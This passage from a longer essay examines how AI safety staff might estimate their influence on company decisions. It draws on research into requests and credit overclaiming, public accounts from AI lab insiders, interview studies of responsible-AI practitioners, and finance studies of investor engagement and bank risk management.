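The evidence so far suggests that insiders exaggerate their influence, but they may underestimate it before they speak up. In *If you need help, just ask*, Flynn and Lake (2008) ran six studies in which people predicted how often others would agree to a direct request. The requests included filling in questionnaires, lending a phone and escorting the asker to the gym, according to PsyBlog's *Ask For Help*. In the first three studies, people underestimated the likelihood of agreement by as much as 50 percent. Flynn and Lake could also produce the error by having people take the perspective of the asker or the potential helper. They attribute it to the awkwardness of saying no, which askers tend to overlook.

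Later researchers have found the same pattern with other requests. Zhao and Epley review this work in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*. They call the effect reliable and note that it extends even to unethical requests, such as asking someone to vandalise a library book. Newark, Flynn and Bohns (Bohns is Lake's later name) suspected that people also wrongly assume that someone who has turned them down once will do so again. If so, a researcher whose memo failed in January may be too pessimistic about trying again in March.

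In Flynn and Lake's research, however, people overestimated how many others would help when they used a look to show that they needed it, or handed over a questionnaire with the request written on it. A memo is closer to the written request than to a question asked in person. It is easy to leave unanswered, and its author may wrongly take the silence for serious consideration. A safety researcher therefore has a reason to follow up her memo with a conversation in which she asks the head of product for a specific test.

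These results are compatible with overclaiming because the two kinds of study measure different things. Suppose a researcher makes ten requests in a year and expects the company to grant two, but it grants four. Other people also argued for all four changes, and her fair share of the credit, perhaps calculated as a Shapley value, is a quarter of each, but she thinks she deserves half. She has underestimated her success rate by half and overestimated her share of the credit by a factor of two. These errors do not cancel out, because her pessimism affects whether she makes the requests at all, while her overclaiming affects what she later tells a donor.

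Bohns and Flynn (2013) propose five conditions that may weaken or reverse people's tendency to underestimate their influence. One is making a comparative judgement, as when someone divides credit between herself and her colleagues. Another is having almost no actual influence, which leaves little room to underestimate it. A junior safety researcher who wants the company to stop a training run may well be in this position.

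Agreement was also easier to interpret in these studies than it is in a company. A stranger who lends a phone has done what the asker wanted. An executive can agree to "look into" more testing to avoid an awkward refusal and then do nothing, or can agree to tests he had already planned. The experiments support asking more often than one's instincts suggest, but an executive's agreement is still weak evidence that the request changed anything.

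### Private and public suggestions

A quiet approach might succeed more often because it spares the decision maker embarrassment. *Public versus Private Voice* (Isaakyan, 2018), a doctoral thesis on how managers react when employees raise ideas and concerns, found that managers were less likely to react favourably to public suggestions because they worried more about their image. "Public" here means in front of other people at work, so a point that a safety researcher raises in a launch review is public even if nobody outside the company hears of it, while a memo or one-on-one talk beforehand is private.

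In the fictional case, an observer gave the researcher's claim a probability of 0.2 before seeing any evidence. The finding supports a somewhat higher starting probability for a private memo than for the same argument made in a full meeting. It does not help much in choosing between 0.05 and 0.5, because it compares two ways of speaking up and does not show how often either one works, especially when the suggestion would delay the company by six weeks.

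Isaakyan also found that employees who generally speak up in public have a greater capacity to change their group or organisation in the long run. This is compatible with the result about managers' reactions, because a manager may resist a public suggestion at first while colleagues who heard it take it up and repeat it later. Alternatively, people with more standing may be more willing to speak in public, and their standing, not the speaking, may bring about the changes. If the first explanation is right, safety staff who always work in private may get more individual requests granted but still achieve less over several years.

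Isaakyan found that employees who are close to their manager and trust him tend to raise issues in private, however open he seems to public discussion. Private suggestions in everyday work may therefore succeed partly because they often come from people already close to the manager. A confidential memo from a safety researcher who has never met the head of product may not be received as well.

### A partial correction for overclaiming

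Thinking about other people's contributions reduces overclaiming. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) tested this in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, surveying people who had written articles with three to six authors in five journals of organisational behaviour. Of the 484 they wrote to, 197 replied. They asked 108 only what percentage of the work they had done. The other 89 first wrote down their co-authors' initials and thought about what each person had contributed, then gave a percentage for every author, including themselves.

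To compare articles with different numbers of authors, the researchers multiplied each person's claimed share of the work by the number of authors. The average was 140 percent for those who considered only themselves and 123 percent for those who considered their co-authors. For an article with four authors, this is the difference between claiming 35 percent of the work and 31 percent. The averages differed by 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29), which is a small effect by the usual standards of psychology.

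Schroeder later called the 140 percent "implausible", but Caruso and colleagues warn against comparing either figure with 100. First authors were much more likely to reply than fourth authors, and they had probably done more of the work. The experiment therefore shows that the exercise lowers claims, but not that the lower claims are right. The handgrip contest gives better evidence of accuracy, because everyone in each team answered. When members of six-person teams estimated their teammates' shares first, the total fell from 122.8 percent to roughly 105, a figure inferred from the overall average of 114.

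To test whether claims fall only because people who give everyone a percentage make the numbers add up to 100, Schroeder and colleagues had some of the MBA students only report their group's size and list its members before rating themselves. Their claims still fell. Schroeder also describes an earlier study by Savitsky and colleagues, in which Harvard students drew pictures of their former teammates and claims for one task fell from 143 percent to nearly 107. That drop is much larger than the one among the journal authors, so the 0.29 should not be taken as a constant.

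Warning people about the bias is unlikely to be enough. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, found that people think they are less prone to various biases than others are. Participants who had rated themselves as better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate, even after reading about people's tendency to overrate themselves.

The number of examples people list also affects how much credit they claim. Caruso and colleagues asked 101 people in a Harvard dining hall to recall a group project and list either three or ten things they had contributed to it. Those who listed three then claimed more of the credit than those who listed ten (164 percent versus 135 percent on the same adjusted scale). People think of three examples easily, which makes them feel they did a lot, but struggling to find ten makes them doubt it. A grant report that asks for "your three biggest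 achievements" may therefore encourage exaggeration.

The safety researcher could apply the correction before telling anyone that her memo delayed the launch. She would list who else had argued for a delay and what each of them did, along with the incident and the regulator's letter. But the participants in these experiments knew who their teammates were. In a company that restricts information internally, she may not know that a security engineer had already taken the same argument to the chief executive, and would then leave the engineer off her list.

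The exercise can also make the people who do the most less willing to stay with the group. Among the journal authors who had considered their colleagues' work, those who claimed more of the credit were less interested in working with the same group again, averaging 4.7 on a seven-point scale against 5.5 for those who claimed less. Among authors who had thought only about themselves, the difference was not significant. The dining-hall experiment produced the same pattern when the researchers manipulated how much people felt they had contributed. Schroeder notes that the effect did not appear in competitive groups, where members earn individual recognition. A safety team usually works towards a common goal, so a manager who runs this exercise after every launch might get more accurate claims but lose the person who did most of the work.

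## What insiders report about their own influence

None of the people in those experiments worked on AI safety. The most direct evidence about people who do is what they say about their own work. Some have explained publicly why they joined an AI company or why they gave up on one, and researchers have interviewed larger numbers of staff in similar jobs.

### Why people join

Holden Karnofsky cofounded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and joined Anthropic in 2025. He explained why that July in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He argued that a company at the frontier can reduce risk in ways nobody else can, by developing safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, trying out policies that regulators might later impose, and finding out what advanced AI can do. He also thinks outside groups have their own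 advantages and can achieve as much.

Karnofsky's argument is mostly about what Anthropic achieves, and it could hold even if the safety staff there never changed an executive's mind. For example, an engineer who builds a filter against misuse needs the company's money and models, but may not need to persuade anyone that the filter is a good idea. So someone can accept the argument and still not know whether memos and meetings influence executives at Anthropic.

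The argument also depends on a counterfactual that nobody can observe. Critics say Anthropic speeds up the race to build more powerful AI. Karnofsky answers that many people in the industry don't want to slow down, so if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. He would like slower progress, but thinks their absence would do more harm than good. Asked what would make Anthropic stop, Karnofsky, speaking for himself, said he would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his answer would depend on whether a pause would lead governments or other companies to act. He named no level of capability. His position may be sensible, but it gives outsiders no forecast to check later.

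Karnofsky also has a conflict of interest, which he does not hide. His wife is a cofounder and the president of Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in it, and 80,000 Hours comments that nobody could see him as independent wherever he worked. He would have reason to speak well of Anthropic whether or not it reduced the danger, so his verdict on the company is weak evidence. His arguments can still be judged on their merits, which don't depend on who makes them.

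Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, expressed more doubt about his move. He left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how Claude, its AI model, should behave. He put the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, thought Anthropic might cause this, and believed no company had an adequate plan to prevent it. He still judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he was less sure of this than he wanted to be, and he went partly to get more direct evidence.

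Carlsmith also had doubts about the job, because better instructions will not help much if the main danger comes from models that disobey them. And he was wary of any case for Anthropic that relied on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business. His account is more informative than a general endorsement because it distinguishes requests that would hurt the business a little from those that would hurt it a lot. He has some confidence that Anthropic will do useful things it can afford, but much less that it would drop out of the race if it ought to. Similarly, Shlegeris thinks the safeguards most likely to last are those that bother nobody.

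Before he started, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He had already published his main views on AI, so readers can see whether they change. He plans to keep in touch with people who see AI differently, but he did not rule out learning from his new colleagues. If his views do change, it will be hard for outsiders to tell whether he learned something or absorbed the opinions around him.

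### Whether money affects what insiders ask for

When Carlsmith announced the move, a reader asked why he was accepting equity. The reader thought that someone who helps assess Claude should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to take the equity for now and reconsider as his role became clearer. His reasons were partly that he could give money away and partly that he valued the freedom and security it would bring.

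Another Anthropic employee then wrote that equity made very little difference to their own decisions. When arguing internally for things that would cost the company money, the employee did not notice equity influencing them and was not sure they had ever thought about it then. Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders would find this plausible but remained confident, and said other pressures felt much stronger, including the social environment, a secure and prestigious job, and the appeal of having inside knowledge.

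The reply is right that the employee's statement is almost no evidence either way. An employee whom the equity had influenced without their noticing would write the same thing as one it had not influenced. Participants in the research on the bias blind spot were also sure of their own accuracy. But the reply shows only that the employee could not rule out such influence by introspection, not that equity distorts anyone's advocacy.

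Money might also influence employees before they advocate for anything. Suppose it makes an employee less likely to think of asking for a six-month pause and more likely to think of asking for another week of tests. He could then review every request he had made and honestly find no sign that money had mattered, because he would not have asked for the pause. Comparing what staff with and without equity ask for would be more informative, although people who turn down so much money probably differ from their colleagues in other ways.

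Another participant in the exchange suggested that equity could even make an insider more persuasive, because she can tell colleagues that the safer choice will cost her money too. The same person thought it better to have no stake when speaking to the public, because many people already believe that AI companies warn of extinction to help their business. A safety researcher who gave up her equity might therefore gain credibility with outsiders but lose some with the executives she most needs to persuade.

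### Why people leave

Former staff are freer to criticise, and their best-known accounts are gloomy. Jan Leike, who had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities, said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He told the New York Times that he had urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to turn the company towards safety, and that Altman claimed to agree but not much changed. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit with a warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested.

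Kokotajlo also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said it would not take equity away for that reason.) His willingness to lose that much makes it very likely that he meant what he said, but it is much weaker evidence about whether someone else could have persuaded Altman, or whether Kokotajlo had more effect than he realised.

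When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that he had done much of what he set out to do there, and that he had already told the executives and the board a good deal about where the company fell short. He thought he could now achieve more outside, where he would be less biased and could publish more freely. By his own account, then, the leaders had heard his concerns, but that doesn't establish how much of his advice they followed.

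Current and former staff of the same company would give different accounts of their influence, because people who believe their work matters have more reason to stay. At a hypothetical company with 100 safety staff, half think they have changed an important decision. Over a year, 10 percent of that half leave, along with 40 percent of the others. Of the 75 people who remain, 45 (60 percent) think they have changed an important decision, compared with five of the 25 who left (20 percent). A journalist who talks to only one of these groups will get a skewed impression of the company, too favourable from current staff or too harsh from former staff.

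Quoting one person from each group does not solve this. The average of 60 and 20 percent is 40 percent, which is lower than the original 50 because three times as many people stayed as left. The journalist would have to weight the two groups by size and then allow for who agrees to talk. Current staff may need permission, and people who left contentedly have little reason to say so publicly. Even a perfect sample would show only what staff believe about their influence, and the experiments on overclaiming give reason to doubt those beliefs.

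Staying or leaving may also change what people believe about their own influence. A researcher who turned down other careers to join an AI company will not want to conclude that she achieved nothing, and one who resigned may find it easier to blame the leadership than to admit that he argued badly. In an online debate over whether anyone should work at these companies, one participant suspected that almost everybody thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everybody.

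### Looking beyond public statements

Researchers who seek out staff can reach people who would never publish a statement themselves. Meyerson and Scully began with 30 interviews across a wide range of occupations. In 1995 Meyerson interviewed 182 people in three companies and 56 other professionals who described themselves as change agents. Across all these interviews, she spoke to doctors, investment bankers, architects and a Navy admiral, among others.

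The later studies are about AI, but they mainly cover staff who try to make ordinary products fairer, more transparent or otherwise more responsible. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people from 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Many were recommended by other participants. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and eleven did this work in their own time on top of their official jobs. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

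Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of this kind of work, published up to August 2025. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously written studies that met the review's criteria. They point out that researchers have paid too little attention to frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The findings may not carry over to those companies. A fairness specialist at a large software company may have less standing than a safety researcher whose employer says it exists to make AI safe, but she may be asking for much less.

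### What moved decisions, according to staff

Participants in the study by Rakova and colleagues said their organisations usually acted only under outside pressure, most often from disastrous media coverage. Some staff tried to create that pressure in advance by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One sent influential colleagues screenshots of an algorithm's bad results. In several cases, the company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

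If this is typical, many claims of quiet influence resemble the third case in the earlier table. There, the incident made the company willing to delay, and then either the memo or the letter could cause the delay. The insider supplies a proposal when events have made the company ready to listen. She deserves some credit, since newspapers rarely specify which test to run, but she would overstate her influence if she compared the company's behaviour with what it did before the scandal.

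Ali and colleagues heard more about personal relationships. A participant they call Dave tried to find out who had the most influence on a product team, so that the right people would be there when he presented his results. Another, Kate, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help the team make a better product. Staff also did better when a team consulted them early, while it could still change direction easily, but teams often came to them just before a launch, when any serious recommendation meant a delay.

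Deng and colleagues found that practitioners proposed four ways to win more support: making the work take less effort, showing that it protected long-term profit and reputation, pointing to customers who wanted it, and citing present and future regulation. None requires an executive to share the insider's reasons, so they are useful to someone who fears a catastrophe that her managers consider far-fetched. But an argument from reputation will not stop a project whose dangers the public would never hear about, and according to several studies in the review, arguments from profit tend to produce superficial changes.

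Meyerson thinks insiders who want large and specific changes do better by acting together. Her most striking example is Barbara Waugh, the personnel director of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories. The company's executives had decided not to offer benefits to the partners of gay employees. Waugh collected employees' experiences and turned them into a 25-minute play, which staff performed 60 times in six months, including once for the chief executive. The company reversed its decision within those six months. The play may well have been decisive, but employees had been raising the issue for a decade, and a chorus in the play read out the names of competitors that already offered the benefits. The competitors' example might have changed the executives' minds without the play.

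The campaign was also not quiet. For an AI company, stopping the training of a model would be a larger change than adding an employee benefit, so if Meyerson is right, a researcher who wants that is unlikely to get far with a private memo and would do better to find colleagues who agree. Private influence is better suited to what Meyerson calls small wins, changes minor enough that the organisation does not resist them.

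### How staff measured success

Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said they had no measure that captured the true effect of their work. Product teams tracked clicks, new users and revenue, so some staff described their work in financial terms, for example by arguing that fixing a problem before a launch costs less than fixing it afterwards. Many of the volunteers at one organisation did not know how to present the work in their performance reviews.

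Managers could also set a standard of proof that nobody could meet. James, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, had interned at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to find evidence that harm connected to the platform would cost the company more money than restraining the platform would. He said he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The team might therefore have had no success to report even if it was right about every danger.

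When people cannot measure the harm they prevented, they may count whatever they can. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies judged some practitioners partly on whether they produced good documentation. Documents are easy to check for and can help later reviewers, but a team could meet a documentation target for a year without changing any product.

Meyerson usually counts the adoption of a new policy or practice as success. A trainee at a Swiss bank, whom she calls David Welton, spent a year persuading his fellow trainees that the bank should audit its social responsibility. The executives approved the plan and put him jointly in charge of starting it. He had changed a decision, which is more than being heard, but she doesn't say in her article whether the audit made the bank more responsible.

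### What got in the way

The ethics staff who spoke to Ali and colleagues seldom met open hostility. They mostly found product teams agreeable, but those teams had launch dates to meet, and their managers judged them on measures such as revenue and monthly users. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to persuade people. One staff member, James, had three bosses in three months. A safety researcher who has spent a year gaining an executive's trust could likewise lose most of her influence in a reorganisation, even if her arguments had been persuasive.

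Rakova and colleagues' interviewees also described confusion over whose job it was to deal with a problem. Several said colleagues listened to their concerns because of their own seniority. One data scientist, who had volunteered to help, saw ethical problems but found that the more senior people who made the decisions were not open to scrutiny. If rank matters this much, a junior researcher should be cautious about copying the methods of a senior one who credits his success to tact.

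According to Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. The 161 include the study by Rakova and colleagues, and most of the others use similar methods, so these reports are not independent tests. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies included a controlled experiment. Staff in almost any department will also say that it needs more money, which makes their complaints weaker evidence. Still, so much agreement across different companies and years makes it unlikely that the complaint comes from a few badly run firms.

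The review also found signs of progress. Studies from before 2023 often described individuals who improvised, while later ones report more specialised jobs, regular tests and formal reviews. One study interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought people in general had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Interviewing the same people twice helps because, with new participants in 2023, some of the optimism might have come from pessimists having left the field.

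### Whom the researchers did not ask

Nearly all these accounts come from the people who were trying to exert influence. Neither Meyerson's article nor the two AI interview studies compare an insider's account with that of the manager who made the decision. Ali and colleagues came closest when they interviewed Siva, a director at a large technology company whose job had no direct connection with ethics. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, but he said that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed.

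The same researchers wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms to ask about their companies' responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. Six people are too few to support a general conclusion, and a manager can follow a rule without knowing who wrote it. But product managers make the decisions that ethics staff most want to change, and interviews with the staff alone would not have shown that most of these managers had never heard of them.

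Insiders' reports also lack comparison cases. Suppose most insiders who succeeded say they first found allies. To learn whether the allies helped, we would need to know how many other insiders found allies and failed, and how often a company made the same change when nobody had pressed for it. Meyerson's article focuses on Waugh, Welton and Rick Fox, the operations manager of an oil platform, who all got much of what they wanted. It gives no success rate for the other people she interviewed. Fox persuaded the platform's workers to plan their work more safely and cooperate across departments, but his authority as manager may explain the change better than his technique.

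The hardest people to find for interviews are those who saw no result from their efforts. Someone who raised a concern once, got no answer and went back to work is unlikely to describe himself as a change agent, and his colleagues are unlikely to recommend him to an interviewer. The researcher also won't hear about a remark that changed a decision if the person who made it never found out. The interviews therefore miss both failures and successes, and nobody can tell from them which are more common among the missing cases. Confidentiality keeps still more people from being interviewed, perhaps including those with the most to tell.

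### What only insiders know

These gaps make insiders poor judges of how much they achieved, but they are much better witnesses, and often the only ones, to what they wanted and the order in which things happened. Waugh, for example, once planned a conference on sustainability at Hewlett-Packard, but the company cancelled all conferences to save money. She renamed the event a customer visit, removed the posters that called it a conference, and told interested employees they could come. In September 1998, 150 people attended. A historian relying on the company's files might well conclude that Hewlett-Packard had held a meeting for its customers, because some of the speakers did come from important customers, but Waugh told Meyerson that the customer visit was "smoke and mirrors". Kate's ethical concerns would be just as hard to recognise in a record of her advice on product quality.

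Insiders can also describe events that nobody wrote down. In the fictional case of the delayed launch, the researcher might have persuaded the executives over lunch in January, before she sent her memo. Unless a private message about it leaks, only the people there can say what happened. Her account would be easier to check than a claim that she delayed the launch by six weeks, because the executives could confirm or deny that she had raised the subject. So an interviewer would learn more by asking her whom she spoke to, when, and what they already intended to do than by asking how much difference she made.

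Insiders can also explain why they left. Dave told Ali and colleagues that he left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics. He said that if a serious problem had surfaced around a launch, he would have been the one to see it and would in effect have had to become a whistleblower, without protection. His employer's records might show only that he resigned, and an outsider could have assumed that he had lost an argument.

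## Studies in which researchers were given the private record

Interviews with insiders miss most of the attempts that failed. To count those, a researcher needs records made at the time, and AI companies don't share theirs. A few large investors, however, have let finance researchers read their records of trying to influence companies. Pension funds and asset managers often press the companies they own shares in to change, mostly through private letters, calls and meetings. Finance researchers call such an approach an engagement.

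### Letters, meetings and milestones

*The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations* (Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach, 1998) studied the correspondence between TIAA-CREF, a pension fund for American university teachers, and 45 companies it contacted about their governance between 1992 and 1996. TIAA-CREF reached an agreement more than 95 percent of the time. In over 70 percent of cases, the agreement came without a shareholder vote on its proposal, so anyone who followed only the votes would have missed most of its influence.

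The researchers also confirmed that at least 87 percent of the companies that made agreements took steps to comply. However, unlike a safety researcher, TIAA-CREF could put its proposal to the other shareholders if a company refused, which gave managers a reason to settle in private. There were also hardly any refusals to compare with the agreements.

Becht and colleagues had similar access to Hermes, the fund manager owned by British Telecom's pension scheme. In *Returns to Shareholder Activism* (2009), they reported that its UK Focus Fund worked mainly through private interventions, which researchers using only public information could not have observed.

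The largest of these studies, a draft of *Active Ownership* by Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2012), covers many more failures. It analyses the records of a big asset manager that raised environmental, social and governance concerns with American companies from 1999 to 2009. The records cover 613 companies and 2,152 "sequences", each a series of approaches to one company about one issue. The investor got what it wanted in 17.8 percent of these sequences. Success usually took two or three approaches, and the median time from first approach to success was 349 days. Requests about corporate governance succeeded most often, at 24.2 percent, while those about human rights and public health succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

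The 95 and 18 percent success rates measure different things, so they don't show that TIAA-CREF was five times as persuasive. Carleton and colleagues counted agreements about governance, while Dimson and colleagues counted completed changes on many subjects, some of which were costly to the company and mainly benefited its workers or neighbours. Activist pension funds and hedge funds in earlier studies succeeded 40 to 60 percent of the time, and Dimson and colleagues suggest that the investor they studied did worse because of the cost of its requests and its gentler methods. Safety staff's success rate probably also depends heavily on what they ask for. A team that gets nine requests out of ten may be persuasive, or may have learned to ask only for things that nobody minds.

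The 17.8 percent is the share of requests that were followed by a change. It is close only by coincidence to the starting probability of 0.2 in the fictional case of the delayed launch, which is the probability that a memo played a part in a change that had already happened.

### What makes the log usable

The asset manager's log is more useful than a collection of success stories because it includes the failures. The investor recorded each approach as either "Raising Awareness", which warned a company about an issue, or a "Request for Change", which asked for something specific. When a company made the improvement, the investor recorded a "Milestone". The final sample contains 382 milestones. Someone who interviewed the investor's staff about their achievements could have heard 382 true success stories without learning about the other 1,770 sequences.

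A log also needs a goal written down before the outcome is known. An investor who asked a company to publish a recycling plan cannot later count the appointment of a new director as a success. A general warning about recycling would leave more room for interpretation, since almost any environmental measure might seem to be a response to it.

The record also needs a dated milestone, so that a later reader can check that the request came first and see how long the change took. Dates also show when it is too early to call an attempt a failure. The asset manager's records stop in mid-2009, and the success rate falls sharply for sequences that began in 2007 or later, probably because many were still in progress. Conflict can make the wait much longer. At Hermes, according to Dimson and colleagues, the median investment lasted 469 days when the engagement was collaborative and 1,284 days when it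 was confrontational. A safety team that made its final count after a year would record many of its hardest arguments as lost while they were still going on.

The investor recorded its own milestones and had an obvious interest in finding some. Dimson and colleagues thought that the investor used objective criteria and was unlikely to have added entries after seeing how share prices moved. Carleton and colleagues' independent check is more reassuring because it does not rely on the investor's judgement of its own success.

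Finally, the researchers need to compare the targets with companies that the investor did not approach. For each target, Dimson and colleagues looked for companies in the same year and industry with a similar size and ratio of market value to book value, excluding any that the investor had engaged. They found that the investor tended to choose larger, older companies with slower growth, weaker governance and poor recent share performance. Its targets also spent more on advertising, which suggests that they had more reason to worry about their reputation.

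The investor owned only about 0.1 percent of the average target, and its requests were no more likely to succeed where it owned more, so it was not relying much on its votes. Like a safety team, it had to persuade people it could not overrule. According to the published version of *Active ownership* (2015), the investor's environmental and social requests succeeded more often when other activists joined in, which fits Meyerson's view that insiders do better with allies.

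### Companies that were about to change anyway

The log contains milestones only for the companies that the investor approached. To estimate counterfactual impact, we also need to know how many similar companies made the same changes without a letter from anyone.

Suppose an investor approaches 100 companies and 18 make the change it asked for. If 12 of 100 matched companies make the same change unprompted, the investor appears to have caused six of the 18 changes. Even six may be too many, because the investor might choose companies whose managers have already hinted that they are willing, and matching on size and industry would not reveal this. If all 18 had decided before the first letter arrived, the investor caused none of the changes, even if its records are complete and accurate.

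In one of the draft's examples, the investor approached a well-known technology company three times about environmental issues, and recorded a milestone after the company announced, and shareholders approved, a plan to take back and recycle its products. But before the investor's first approach, Greenpeace had publicly demanded that the company become greener. So although the milestone is good evidence that the company changed, it is poor evidence of who caused the change. For 46.6 percent of the investor's engagements, public news about the target company had appeared in the preceding week, though only some of it concerned the issue the investor raised.

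The investor may instead have picked mostly hard cases, in which case comparing its targets with other companies would understate its influence. An investor that wanted easy wins would probably not have chosen companies with weak governance, or made more approaches per sequence on human rights and business ethics than on any other topic. But an investor can fail 82 percent of the time and still owe most of its successes to companies that were ready to change.

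Safety staff also choose their targets. They may raise an issue when an executive seems receptive, which would make them look more effective than they are. They may also concentrate on the most dangerous projects, where the company has most to lose by stopping. An investor could remove the problem by listing 200 suitable companies and approaching 100 of them at random. A safety team could randomize which minor suggestions it makes, but it would be reckless to decide at random whether to report a serious danger, so process tracing is still the better method for serious cases.

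### What share prices add

Dimson and colleagues also examined whether shareholders gained from the engagements. In the draft, the targets' shares beat the market by an average of 1.8 percent in the year after the first approach. The gain was 4.4 percent when the engagement succeeded, and the market did not react when it failed. Yeoh (2017), in *Active Ownership Academic Study*, quotes a later version with an average gain of 2.3 percent, adjusted for company size. The published abstract reports the same contrast between success and failure.

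The study does not establish that the investor's advice made the companies more valuable, because the companies that refused are not a fair comparison group. Those that agreed were larger, held more cash, and spent less on research and capital investment, so they could better afford the changes. Their managers may also have been better at responding to problems, in which case their shares might have risen without any engagement. Most of the gain came in the 12 months after the first approach, so for many companies it came before the milestone. Dimson and colleagues think other investors noticed the improvements before the investor recorded them. But the timing would look much the same if other investors had noticed companies that were already improving before the first approach.

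Share price also measures what owners gain, not how much harm the company avoids. If an investor persuades a factory to spend heavily on cleaner air, the neighbours may benefit while the shares fall. An AI company that delays a dangerous model may similarly lose money. A finance researcher who judged the safety team by the company's value could then count the team's best work as a failure.

### Measuring insiders by their standing

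Risk managers at banks have a job more like that of safety staff, because they have to restrain traders and executives who may earn large bonuses by taking risks that could later ruin the bank. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, compared how much formal power these managers had with how their banks performed, especially in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They took almost all their information from public filings and did not ask the managers what they had achieved, so their method is useful where companies will not open their private files.

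Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed banking groups, which held 78 percent of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index from six facts about each bank in each year. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors had experience in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee. The researchers combined the six into one score using principal component analysis, a statistical technique, so they did not have to choose the weights themselves.

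Their main outcome was "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Across the whole sample, this was 4.7 percent a day. Banks with a higher score before the crisis had lower tail risk during it, along with fewer bad loans and higher profits. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with about 11 percent lower tail risk. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5 and 13 percent, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. For an average bank, that would be a modest drop in the loss on a bad day, from 4.7 percent to between 4.1 and 4.4 percent.

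A cautious bank might both avoid risks and pay its risk managers well, even if the risk managers had no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this objection by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the influence of any unchanging culture. Because a bank could still become more cautious over time, they also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management around the Russian financial crisis of 1998, and the result held. They still think both explanations are probably true to some extent and very difficult to separate.

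How the risk managers might have protected their banks is less clear. Banks with high scores held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled more fully for size. The title of chief risk officer cannot explain much either, because someone at every bank in the sample held it by 2008. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board committee, lower tail risk and a smaller share of bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with the committee's quality, while higher profits were associated mainly with the officer's pay. If the same is true of AI companies, a safety researcher might do more good by getting a knowledgeable person onto the board's safety committee than by winning a promotion.

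Outsiders could build a similar index for AI companies by recording whether the head of safety is an executive, who appoints the internal reviewers, and how often the board's safety committee meets. OpenAI would lose marks because its chief executive appointed the first members of its Safety Advisory Group. But privately held AI companies don't have to publish the pay of their five highest-paid executives, as listed banks do. The index would also miss the influence of a junior researcher whose memo persuaded everyone, and it could give a company a high score even if nobody listens to its head of safety. Ellul and Yerramilli took a similar possibility seriously for banks, which might appoint risk managers merely to satisfy regulators.

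### What an AI company could copy

A safety team could copy most features of the investor's log. It could record every request, the change it wanted and the date of any result, and have someone outside the team check the results. Similar problems that the team noticed but did not press, perhaps because it was short of time, would take the place of the companies that the investor never approached. The team would have to record those problems too, and later find out how many the AI company fixed anyway.

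Getting a large enough sample would be difficult. Suppose the company fixes 18 percent of the problems the team presses it to fix and 10 percent of those the team leaves alone. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need roughly 300 problems of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A team of 50 that each made six small requests a year would reach 300 requests within a year, though it might be hard to find as many comparable problems that the team had left alone. Launches and large training runs, the decisions that worry safety staff most, are far too rare to study this way. Combining several companies would not help much, because only a few develop the most capable models, whereas Dimson and colleagues had 613 companies. The method is therefore best suited to requests for extra tests and stricter defaults.

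The team would also need a measure of how much safer the company had become. Ellul and Yerramilli could use bad loans and falling share prices because banks suffer losses every year and a crisis then exposed the worst risks. The disaster that many AI safety staff fear has not happened, so nobody can check which companies were better prepared for it. Counting smaller incidents might mislead, because a team that improves its monitoring will find incidents it would previously have missed.

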